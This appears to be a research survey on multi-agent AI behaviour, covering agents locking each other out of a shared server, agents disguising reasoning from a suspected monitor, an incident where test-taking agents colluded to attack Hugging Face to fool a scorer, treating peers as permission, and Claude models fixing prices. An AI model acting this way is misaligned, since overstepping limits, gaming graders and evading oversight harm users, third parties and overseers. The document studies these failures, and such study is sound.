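Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes. The last column of the table shows what each outcome would usually mean for the three users.

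| Outcome | What happens | Who gets the version they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent takes away the others' access | The winner's user |
| Passivity | All agents but one refuse to take part | The remaining agent's user |
| Truce | All agents agree to stand down or to settle the matter another way | Depends on the agreement |
| Not settled | The fight continues until time runs out | Nobody, or whoever is ahead at the end |

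Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 out of 120. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled, with dozens of fights still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled most of their fights within two hours.

Truces often began when agents realised the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. These agents apologised in notes attached to the code, removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent that had hidden a program from the others wrote that its peers "have behaved with integrity", while it had behaved badly.

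The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more restrained than it was. Some truces came only after one agent had locked out the others, taking sole control of the server, and then reversed the lockout. Anthropic describes this as happening "often" in one passage and in "some runs" in another. These episodes are counted as truces along with those in which no agent lost access.

Capability therefore doesn't guarantee restraint. A more capable agent may be better at recognising a misunderstanding, but it can also seize control faster. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which covers their abilities and safety, reports that Mythos 5 occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to achieve users' goals, at a somewhat higher rate than Opus 4.8. In some cases, measurements of the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware it was overstepping.

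Recognising that an action could cause harm does not necessarily stop an agent either. A Mythos Preview agent in the rewriting experiment considered revoking the others' access, which it noted was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would make the live system unusable. The argument for revoking access gets stronger as the fight goes on, and all three copies may reach it at about the same time.

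All 120 episodes for each model used the same scenario, so the results do not predict how often a model would make peace in a different dispute. The experiment also used only Claude models, and agents from different companies might find it harder to guess one another's motives.

### A contest with a likely winner

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents invented a tournament in which they compared how well the application performed in each language, and the winner kept the codebase.

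An agent assigned to Rust thought the parties should agree on "an objective, verifiable criterion" and observed that Rust would probably win. It called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". In its reasoning, it also reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping" (choosing a measure because of who it favours). The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gracefully gave up the codebase.

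Speed is a legitimate criterion for choosing a programming language, and Rust programs tend to be fast. But companies also choose a language because their staff know it or because it works well with their other software. If someone asked for TypeScript for either of those reasons, a speed test did not address that reason.

The losing agents also accepted poor odds. Suppose a person choosing among the three requests would have been equally likely to pick any of them, while the contest gave the Rust agent an 80% chance of winning and the other two 10% each. The contest then lowered the other two agents' chances from 33% to 10% each. If the Go agent cared only about its own user's request, it should have asked for a person to decide, or at least for a different criterion.

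Accepting the test makes more sense if the only alternative is to keep fighting, because a 10% chance of winning is better than a server on which no version survives. The losers may also have found the test fair, and once they had agreed to it, they kept their word even though this went against their users' interests.

### When a truce fails the users

The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that although the agents in the tournaments succeeded in reaching truces, delegation failed because two of the three users lost what they had asked for through an agreement they had no part in.

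With three incompatible requests for one live backend, at most one user could get what they asked for. A tournament and a lockout both leave one user satisfied and two disappointed, so counting satisfied users doesn't distinguish them. A tournament does less damage to the server and at least gives a reason for choosing the winner. But in both cases the agents make a choice that belongs to the people who gave the instructions, or to whoever manages those people.

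A lockout, like one-sided grabbing on the test server, might not count as conflict under Hammond and colleagues' definition. An unsettled fight that leaves no working version does count, because letting any one agent finish would have helped its user without leaving the others worse off. The definition helps identify waste but is little help in judging whether the right user won.

Agents also cannot give one another permission that their users have withheld. The Anthropic system card describes a subagent that cited its supervising agent's instruction as approval to edit a running job, although both agents had acknowledged that a human had told the subagent not to edit it. Similarly, an agreement among three agents to drop two users' requests does not give them the users' permission to do so.

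Asking a human has a cost as well, since people use agents partly to avoid interruptions. Suppose the company that owns the server gains 1 from having the right version in service and loses d if the agents install the wrong one. Waiting for an answer costs c, and the person who answers always picks the right version. If the agents would pick it themselves with probability q, asking is better when

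1 − c > q − (1 − q)d, or equivalently c < (1 − q)(1 + d).

In a lockout, the fastest or most aggressive agent wins, so the chance that the right version wins (q) is about 1/3. If the wrong version does half as much harm as the right version does good (d = 0.5), asking is better unless the delay would lose as much value as the right version provides. If the agents hold a tournament based on something the company cares about, q might be 0.9, and asking is better only when the delay loses less than 15% of that value.

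Agents can therefore reasonably settle small, reversible matters among themselves, such as whose tests run first. They should ask the users when a mistake would be hard to undo or when the answer depends on something only the users know, as the choice of language probably does. To lose less time while waiting for an answer, each agent could keep building its version without deploying it. The company could keep the losing versions in case it changes its mind.

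An agent that withdraws without telling anyone avoids further damage but still fails its user, who may assume that the work is going ahead. Withdrawing also lets whichever agent persists longest carry out its instructions.

### The case that probably inspired the experiment

Anthropic says that a behaviour it had seen "in real-world deployment" inspired the experiment, but it does not identify the case. The most likely candidate is in Anthropic's June system card, which describes a "multiagent turf war", a term the August study also uses.

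When Mythos 5 agents were solving maths problems, a fault in the surrounding software sometimes started several of them in the same directory. They had to share files, tools and a limit on how often they could send requests to an outside service. Many shut down other agents and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. They disguised their own processes, launched decoys, and wrote programs to remove what they took to be duplicates.

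The maths agents had compatible instructions, since each could solve its problem without stopping the others. They fought over a shared workspace, much as the agents that flooded the job queue had competed for bandwidth. According to the commentary on the rewriting experiment, researchers deliberately gave the agents conflicting tasks and full administrative control, two conditions that rarely coincide in normal use. This is less reassuring given the maths case, where an accidentally shared directory was enough to start a fight.

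Some of the maths agents also wrongly concluded that an automated safeguard was scanning their reasoning for certain keywords and shutting them down, so they switched to what they called a "disguised vocabulary". An agent that hides its reasoning from a suspected safeguard might do the same with a real one. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no "long-horizon strategic oversight evasion", a category that presumably excludes improvised attempts like these.

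If this behaviour inspired the August experiment, "real-world deployment" is a loose description of where it occurred. Anthropic found it through automated reviews of its internal traffic, which includes both ordinary use and test transcripts, and does not report a similar conflict among customers' agents. The experiment may have had another source that the company has not described.

Anthropic calls such fights very rare and had observed only one case, though it involved many agents. It reports the frequency of several other kinds of misconduct as a share of completions, or individual model responses. That would be a poor measure here, because agents can fight over a workspace only if they share one. The rate of fights among agents that share a workspace would be more useful, but the rewriting experiment cannot provide it because every episode contained a conflict by design.

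More cases may come to light as companies watch their agents more closely. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Tests before release have so far concentrated on other things. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* lists only Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Opus 5 as multi-agent evaluations in developers' system cards. It omits the multi-agent versions of web-search and programming benchmarks in the June card, but these also measure capability.

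Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, expects that as developers train agents more aggressively, overeager agents may turn increasingly subtle mistakes into conflicts, even when they are supposed to cooperate. The maths agents fit this description. Training agents to yield more readily could create a different problem, because a group of agents can more easily recruit an agent to work on their task if it readily drops its own.

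## How other agents change what an agent aims at

The agents in Anthropic's rewriting experiment fought because each kept to its own instruction. Contact with other agents can also draw an agent away from its instruction. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages while working on separate test tasks. Without instructions from any person, about 700 of them then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

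The best evidence about their aims comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, for most of the reading, and warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Its summaries of their motives may therefore be too charitable.

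### From a stuck task to a shared project

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability and retrieve data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution.

On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking others for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the same message board. At first they mostly wanted help with their own tasks, and they soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified vulnerability.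 Their aim then became to deceive the scorer in a way that would work for every task. This led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records showing how the scorer worked.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had already calculated. Hundreds of them spent days on a problem that did not exist because they shared a sincere mistake about how they would be scored. No agent had to lie for this to happen, unlike in the experiment by Yan and colleagues, where honest agents repeated a liar's claim.

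One agent organised much of the work. It had the same task as the agent that started the board but a much larger budget, and it took over that agent's notes. While active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work traceable to it. Some agents worked on such assignments instead of the task OpenAI had set. One wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

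### Other agents as permission

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them continued anyway, reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because nobody had authorised it. A second agent, which also had no right to approve the attack, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first welcomed this as authorisation and went ahead. OpenAI identifies four patterns of misbehaviour behind the incident, one of which is agents adopting goals from one another. It suspects that training agents to work in teams contributed.

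To find out how common such reasons were, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
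| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Almost all of them thought the attack might help them pass the test, so most still had their original aim. The other agents mainly gave them a new way to pursue it. The list has no category for agents that joined because others had, so it doesn't measure how often agents treated their peers' conduct as permission. The investigators also did not have time to check the labels carefully.

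An agent that sincerely wondered whether the attack was allowed should have learned little from the number of participants. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the attack is allowed, or odds of 1 to 4, and each independent judgement in favour doubles the odds. Three such judgements raise the chance to 67%. But if the second and third agents joined only because they saw the first, only one judgement is independent, and the chance is 33%. Hundreds of copies of one model with the same information are closer to the second case.

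At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. Peer influence is one explanation. Another is that the agents were responding to a better opportunity, since participation had been about 20% until one agent confirmed a working way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to discover the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched reached it. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving equally frustrated agents the same means of attack and telling only some of them that their peers were using it.

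One agent refused to join others in breaking into Hugging Face, calling it "clearly unethical." Another asked the group if it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when a peer objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access. So the group could restrain its members as well as encourage them. But agents rarely changed course for ethical reasons. Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some instead raised their concerns on the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

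### Failing a task for the group

Some agents risked failing their own task to help the others. For example, they tried to crash the software they were supposed to break into, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If the experiment failed, they could not restore the original. Other agents recruited volunteers for such experiments, often choosing agents with little budget left.

Suppose an agent has a probability q of passing its own task and would lose that chance by running the experiment. The result would raise the chance of passing by e for each of N other agents. If the agent gives each of the others' success a weight w relative to its own, it should volunteer when

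w × N × e > q.

With 300 other agents and a gain of one percentage point each, N × e is 3, so an agent with a 30% chance of passing should volunteer if w is above 0.1. In the public goods game, the threshold rose with the size of the group because the agents had to split the pot. Here the threshold falls as the group grows, because any number of agents can use the same piece of information, so even slight concern for peers can justify a sacrifice.

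The recruiters appealed to both sides of this inequality. One told a reluctant agent that the result would save "hundreds" and that the agent had nothing to lose because it was already "poisoned". The agents used "poisoned" to mean that an illegitimately obtained flag appeared in their transcript, so they expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did. If q is zero, any positive w is enough. Another agent still had a very large budget and worried about forfeiting its chance, but concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

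In fact, a poisoned agent had a flag that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted, so its q was close to 1. With N × e still at 3, it should have volunteered only if w was above about a third. The agents' shared mistake about the scorer therefore prolonged the search and made them more willing to sacrifice themselves.

Their willingness had limits. One agent devised a way to report information about the scorer after submission, using a script that would run once the agent had stopped, and several others tried it. Shortly before submitting its own work, the first agent estimated that its more ambitious version of the script had at least a 20% chance of spoiling its result and would add little to what the group knew, so it deleted the script.

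Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents trying to free-ride. Yadav and colleagues, by contrast, observed withholding by o3 and GPT-5-mini, even though these models also came from OpenAI. Newer models or different training could explain the difference, but the settings also differed. Agents on the message board had no table of rivals' revenues, and they believed that the others faced the same obstacle.

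### Influence or similarity

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, so they might have behaved alike even without influencing one another. Both similarity and influence led agents to create mailboxes, which were directories on the message board where others could leave them messages. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently without knowing of the first. These two agents had the same idea because they were similar and had the same problem. About eight hours after the second mailbox was created, on 10 July, a third agent inspected an existing mailbox and deliberately copied the idea.

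GPT-5.6 Sol agents made up the other 5%, so the attack did not depend on every participant being the same model. Separately tested agents have worked together without permission outside OpenAI too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an agent that left public offers of collaboration on GitHub and later agents that reused its accounts.

Anderson argues that similarity between agents makes even temporary misbehaviour dangerous. Many copies of a model can turn harmful at once without having a lasting hidden goal. They may all react badly to the same thing in their environment, such as a passage on a website they all visit, or one copy may pass a harmful idea to the rest.

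Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1% chance of misbehaving in a given situation. If the chances are independent, about 12 agents will misbehave each time the situation arises. If the agents always react alike, none will misbehave 99% of the time, and all 1,200 will misbehave the other 1%. The average is 12 in both cases, but a company that tested the second group 20 times would have about an 82% chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

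The July incident combined both routes. Impossible tasks led many agents to look independently for ways to cheat, and they then got a common plan from the message board. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how harmful ideas spread between agents and, according to Anderson, found the risk easy to mitigate so far. He suggests this may be partly because it is hard to simulate ideas that would really arise and catch on in a swarm. A filter can easily catch an obviously strange idea planted by an experimenter, but the ideas that spread on the message board were useful to the agents that received them.

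### Organisations that lose their members' scruples

A group can behave worse than its members would alone, even when no agent persuades another to misbehave. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations built from the same model. In ten of the 12 tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies, so an obvious way to raise profits was one that regulators considered unlawful. In the consultancy, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another. The single agent received a list of the same roles and simulated their discussion before writing its proposal.

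A language model graded each proposal from 1 to 7 against principles adapted from Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than organisations, while organisations did better on business goals. On a request to expand a social media company, for example, single agents scored 6.53 on ethics and organisations scored 3.41. Human raters who did not know which system had written a proposal also found a gap, although their scores agreed only moderately with the language model's (a correlation of 0.57).

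Refusals explain part of the gap. Single agents refused more often, and the grader gave refusals full marks for ethics. Excluding refusals narrowed the gap by about 22%, to 2.27 points. In an organisation, the other agents stopped emailing those that refused and carried on with the willing ones. If each of six agents independently refused half of all jobs, an organisation that continues as long as one member is willing would turn down only 1.6% of them. Copies of one model tend to refuse the same jobs, so the real difference between single agents and organisations is smaller.

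Shen and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to the division of work. An agent that analyses only costs may never consider who the final plan will harm, and an agent that does notice may fail to correct the others. Adding simple reviews did not close the gap. The problem resembles an orchestrator leaving the goal out of a subagent's prompt, except that the missing part here is a restriction on how to reach the goal.

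The researchers designed the tasks to set profit against ethics, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary office work. They also do not claim that every model has such a gap. Because the organisations also got better business scores, another possible explanation is that they simply did more of what the client asked for, including the harmful parts, though this would not change the harm to the people affected.

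Groups may also be harder to correct. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction, including an order to stop. Anderson reports that Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond have shown that agents can each be corrigible while the group they form is not. Suppose two agents have to keep a shared job running, and each restarts the other if it stops. Both obey any order addressed to them. If a person stops one, the other can restart it without disobeying an order, so the job ends only when the person stops both together.

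The organisations in Shen and colleagues' study had a similar weakness, since work could continue after an agent withdrew. The July incident provides less evidence of this weakness. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a successor, so its project continued after it stopped running. But when many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July, activity dropped sharply. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down. Nobody had asked the group as a whole to stop, so the incident does not show whether it would have obeyed.

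### Do swarms become more ambitious?

It makes sense to attribute a goal to a swarm only if the group behaves somewhat like a single agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that a group counts as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal correctly predicts what it does. The members need not have that goal themselves. For example, in a common type of learning program, one part, the critic, aims to predict rewards accurately, while another, the actor, chooses whatever the critic rates highly. The combined program can maximise the real reward even though neither part does so on its own.

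By this standard, the July agents were only partly a collective agent. The aim of deceiving the scorer explains much of what they did together, including their interest in Hugging Face, but not why they sometimes overwrote one another's files or ignored requests to pause.

Anderson argues that swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He calls his three reasons formation, drift and selection.

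Agents with ambitious goals can be overrepresented when a swarm forms. Ambitious goals take more resources, so agents that have them are more likely to get stuck and look for help. Suppose 10% of agents have ambitious goals and get stuck 60% of the time, while the rest have modest goals and get stuck 10% of the time. If only stuck agents join a swarm, 40% of its members will have ambitious goals. If both kinds get stuck equally often, the share stays at 10%.

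The July incident supports only the first half of this argument. According to OpenAI's technical report, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Stuck agents did look for help, but they were stuck because their tasks were extremely hard or impossible, and their goal was to pass a test. Anderson expects ambition to become the main reason agents get stuck as their abilities improve. But there will still be badly specified tasks, and agents stuck on those can have very modest goals.

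Agents' goals can drift within a swarm. If agents occasionally acquire new goals, those with ambitious ones have more reason to recruit others, so ambitious goals may spread. But a goal spreads only if others accept it. For example, if an agent with an ambitious goal approaches five peers and each has a 10% chance of agreeing, it gains 0.5 recruits on average. An agent with a modest goal that approaches two peers, each with a 50% chance of agreeing, gains an average of one. Anderson acknowledges that nobody knows whether ambitious goals spread more easily after accounting for the number of attempts.

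He also concedes that the July swarm kept to a narrow goal. The agent that organised much of the board's work, for example, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software it had to break into. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. But the swarm's range of means expanded. Two-thirds of the agents in the sample wanted infrastructure or credentials that might be broadly useful, and OpenAI says that some stopped considering whether their work would help with their own task. The swarm was harmful despite its narrow goal, since its members broke into another company's production systems to improve a test score.

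If companies shut swarms down, selection will favor those with more persistent and secretive members, because they will last longer. Anderson expects those swarms to be more ambitious too. As evidence of persistence, he notes that the agents built a new message board after OpenAI cleared the first. But nothing could be passed on through the wiped board. The agent that started the main July board discovered the method while probing the system for another purpose, and did not know that some agents had begun communicating by other means a few hours earlier. That looks more like similar agents repeating an invention than a swarm surviving.

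A board that nobody clears can pass practices from one group of agents to another. After 13 July, a new group found the July board and adopted the system of signed messages that earlier agents had created to prevent impersonation. A project or goal could survive in the same way. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, which fits the prediction of persistence. We don't know whether their aims had grown by then, because Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' reasoning only up to 13 July.

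## What training for each setting does to behaviour

OpenAI did not set up the July agents to work together, but it later found signs that training had taught them to. Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever it did before it earned a reward. The reward does not reflect whether the same behaviour would be harmful elsewhere, so a habit learned in one setting can reappear in another, which researchers call generalisation.

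### Taking orders from other agents

OpenAI trains its frontier models to use a collaboration tool that lets a model launch a few subagents and exchange information with them. Working together helps the agents finish the task, which earns reward.

After the incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning its models had written during training and found that, in rare cases, agents without the tool had communicated in other ways. Typically, an agent left a note in shared infrastructure as a reminder to itself. Another agent found the note, inferred that others were present and began using the same place for messages. In a hypothetical example that OpenAI says is close to what it saw, an agent posts its answer to one test question and asks for the answer to another. On 12 May, before the July test, an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file.

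Such exchanges earn rewards because an agent that can read the others' answers is much more likely to succeed. If ten agents each have an independent 20% chance of solving a question, the chance that at least one solves it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. When an agent succeeds this way, training reinforces what it did.

OpenAI measured unauthorised communication over one of the training runs behind the research model that led the attack. It stayed about equally common, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This is consistent with rewards reinforcing the behaviour, although the agents' growing ability may also have contributed. OpenAI believes the behaviour began when the agents generalised from the collaboration tool. It could test this by training the same model without the tool and checking whether the agents still found ways to communicate.

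Anderson attributes a stronger claim to OpenAI, that subagent training played an important role in making agents defer to one another. In the alignment chapter of its technical report, OpenAI blames this training only for the improvised communication, though it says elsewhere that the agents adopted goals from one another and were "not thoroughly discerning about whom they collaborate with".

Subagent training could plausibly cause deference too. A subagent receives its task in a message from another agent, which in training normally has the right to assign it. An agent that obeys every message then earns the same reward as one that first checks the sender's authority, so agents have no incentive to learn to check. The difference matters only in settings like the July message board, where no agent had authority over the others. The July agents did defer to one another, but this explanation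 is a hypothesis.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a small parallel. An AI investigator put the model through 346 simulated scenarios, and in a light review of the results, the testers found only one clear case of seriously concerning behaviour involving AI safety measures. Opus 4.8 was following another AI system's instructions in that case, though one case does not establish a pattern. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents much as OpenAI does, but this is unconfirmed. He would be more worried if ordinary training on difficult tasks had taught agents to collaborate without permission, because developers could not then fix the problem by changing how they train subagents.

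He also predicts that subagents will develop a shorthand that people find hard to read, because training under limits on tokens and turns rewards brief messages.

OpenAI is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. These environments will also have to include legitimate instructions. If every message from a peer in training contained an unauthorised instruction, an agent could earn full reward by ignoring all of them, which would make it useless as a subagent.

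### Rewards for the largest contribution

When all agents in a team receive the same reward, an idle agent gets as much as a busy one, so a developer might instead reward each agent according to its contribution. Anderson predicts that this would encourage free-riding, false claims of credit and attempts to hide useful work. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions on language-model agents.

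Much would depend on how the developer calculates the reward. Suppose each agent's reward is its share of the team's output,

sᵢ = cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ,

where cᵢ is the amount agent i produces. Two agents that produce 10 units each have a share of 50%. If the first teaches the second a trick that raises its output to 15, the team produces 25 units instead of 20, but the first agent's share falls to 40%. Training would therefore teach it to keep the trick to itself.

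When the two agents produce equal amounts, an extra unit from one lowers the other's score as much as losing a unit of its own. This is the relative score from the test server example, with w = −1. In a team of n agents with equal output, each colleague's output has a weight of −1/(n − 1) in an agent's score. In a team of ten, helping one colleague produce an extra unit therefore lowers an agent's score only a ninth as much as losing a unit of its own. A tip that helps all nine by that amount lowers it nine times as much, the same as in the pair, so agents would have the strongest reason to hide their most widely useful discoveries.

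Anderson's example is automated research in which every agent can see the others' code changes. An agent could disguise how its improvement works so that others can't build on it. It could also exaggerate its part in a result, since the reward depends on the contribution the grader sees.

The closest observed behaviour is agents trying to mislead graders about their own tasks. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that the evaluator would not notice they had cheated. None of the attempts it saw to alter tool-use records changed the logs that graders and monitors read. The blogger thezvi reports a milder example in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card. In about one training episode in a thousand, the model considered what might please a grader instead of what the task was meant to achieve. Competing for credit would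 give agents another reason to try to please or mislead graders.

A second model could check the agents' claims, but Anderson warns that if undetected false claims still earn high rewards, training will favour false claims that are harder to detect. Counting help as part of an agent's contribution would at least remove the reason to withhold it. The bonus for sending information in the simulation by Yadav and colleagues worked this way and nearly tripled o3's output, although it changed the agents' incentives during the task, not their training.

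### Learning to win over an audience

The evidence about competitive training is more direct. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win customers, votes and attention, then measured how often the models made false or harmful statements. The title is their name for trading away alignment (a model behaving as its developers intend) for competitive success.

Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. In training, a model wrote two messages about the same item. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different personalities, who commented on both messages and chose one.

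One training method, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it, and discards the other. It minimises

L = −E[log π(m | a)],

where a is the product description, biography or article, m is the winning message with its reasoning, and π is the probability that the model produces it. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the message is true. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the audience's comments.

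The table shows the results of text feedback on new items. The win rate is against the same model before training, so 50% means no improvement. GPT-4o judged which messages misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Win rate | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
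| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model invented a silicone material for a watch case. In a post about a bombing, it changed "at least 78" deaths to 80. After training, both models also used more populist language in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more in social media posts. The exception was Llama's social media disinformation, which fell even though its posts won more often.

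In their abstract, El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs one model's gain in votes (Llama) with another's increase in disinformation (Qwen).

Some of the percentage increases are also large only because the starting rates were low. The 14.0% rise in Llama's deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches among 1,024 products, which could easily be chance. Qwen's deceptive pitches increased by 40% even though its win rate barely changed. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance.

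A simple calculation shows how picking winners can spread falsehoods. Suppose a fraction q of a model's messages are false and a false message beats a true one with probability v. The fraction of winning messages that are false is then

q² + 2q(1 − q)v,

or about 2vq when q is small. If false messages win 60% of the time, they become about 20% more common among the winners. Even if they always won, their share could only double. Qwen's false posts more than doubled with both methods, so selection alone probably doesn't explain the increase. Qwen may also have learned a more vivid style with more specific details, which leaves more room for invention.

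El and Zou also asked people to compare sales pitches from Llama before and after text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The trained model was therefore more persuasive to people as well, though this result does not show that its false claims were the reason. The simulated audience could not check a claim or return a faulty product. Where customers can do both, a lie may hurt a seller more than it helps, so the same kind of training could discourage deception.

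### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

Commercial models go through many kinds of training, so the causes of their behaviour are harder to identify. Andon Labs' tests of successive Claude models offer a natural comparison, because Anthropic used one kind of competitive training on an earlier model and removed it for a later one.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel in Vending-Bench Arena. When it ran a machine alone, it finished with an average of just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, Futurism reports. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also deceived others and fixed prices.

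In May, Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8 and no attempts to gain power over competitors. The model still joined price cartels, though less often than earlier models. In one run, it considered whether the arrangement was collusion, concluded that the simulation allowed it, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they charged less than the agreed price. When it refused to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics.

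Opus 4.8 also earned much less than earlier Opus models. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for an overpriced "membership". It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

Anthropic explains in the system card, quoted by thezvi, that Opus 4.7 had received training in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for Opus 4.8. Anthropic does not describe the rewards. If they depended on profit, an invented price quote that persuaded a supplier to lower its price would have earned the same reward as a real one.

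Opus 4.8 still fixed prices after Anthropic removed the training, so Anderson's claim that the misconduct disappeared is too strong. Other changes may also have made the model more honest. Anthropic reports that, in an audit with about 2,600 investigations per model, Opus 4.8 improved on most measures of honesty towards users. In a separate test, according to thezvi, it reported a flaw in how a program handled data 94% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic studies how individual training environments affect its models, so it may have better evidence than outsiders can get by comparing two finished models.

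Some of the misconduct returned in June with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs reports that in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 did not. In a separate business simulation, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 had more chances to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but it also tried to coordinate prices in more than twice as large a share of its emails.

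Fable 5 often identified its own conduct as wrong. In one run, it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered presenting it as "market stabilization". But it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, however serious it is. It may also have refused because its safety training covered fraud better than collusion.

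The misconduct did not restore the profits. Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 when running a machine alone and finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena.

Anthropic does not seem to have explained why the misconduct returned. Andon Labs published its results for Fable 5 12 days after those for Opus 4.8, so the two models were probably in development at the same time, and Fable 5 may still have had some of the training that Anthropic removed from Opus 4.8. The cause may instead be a new form of business training, which Anthropic said it was working on. The explanation for Opus 4.7 may not apply to Opus 4.6, because Anthropic has not tied Opus 4.6's cartel to the same training.

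### Does an honest agent have to be easy to cheat?

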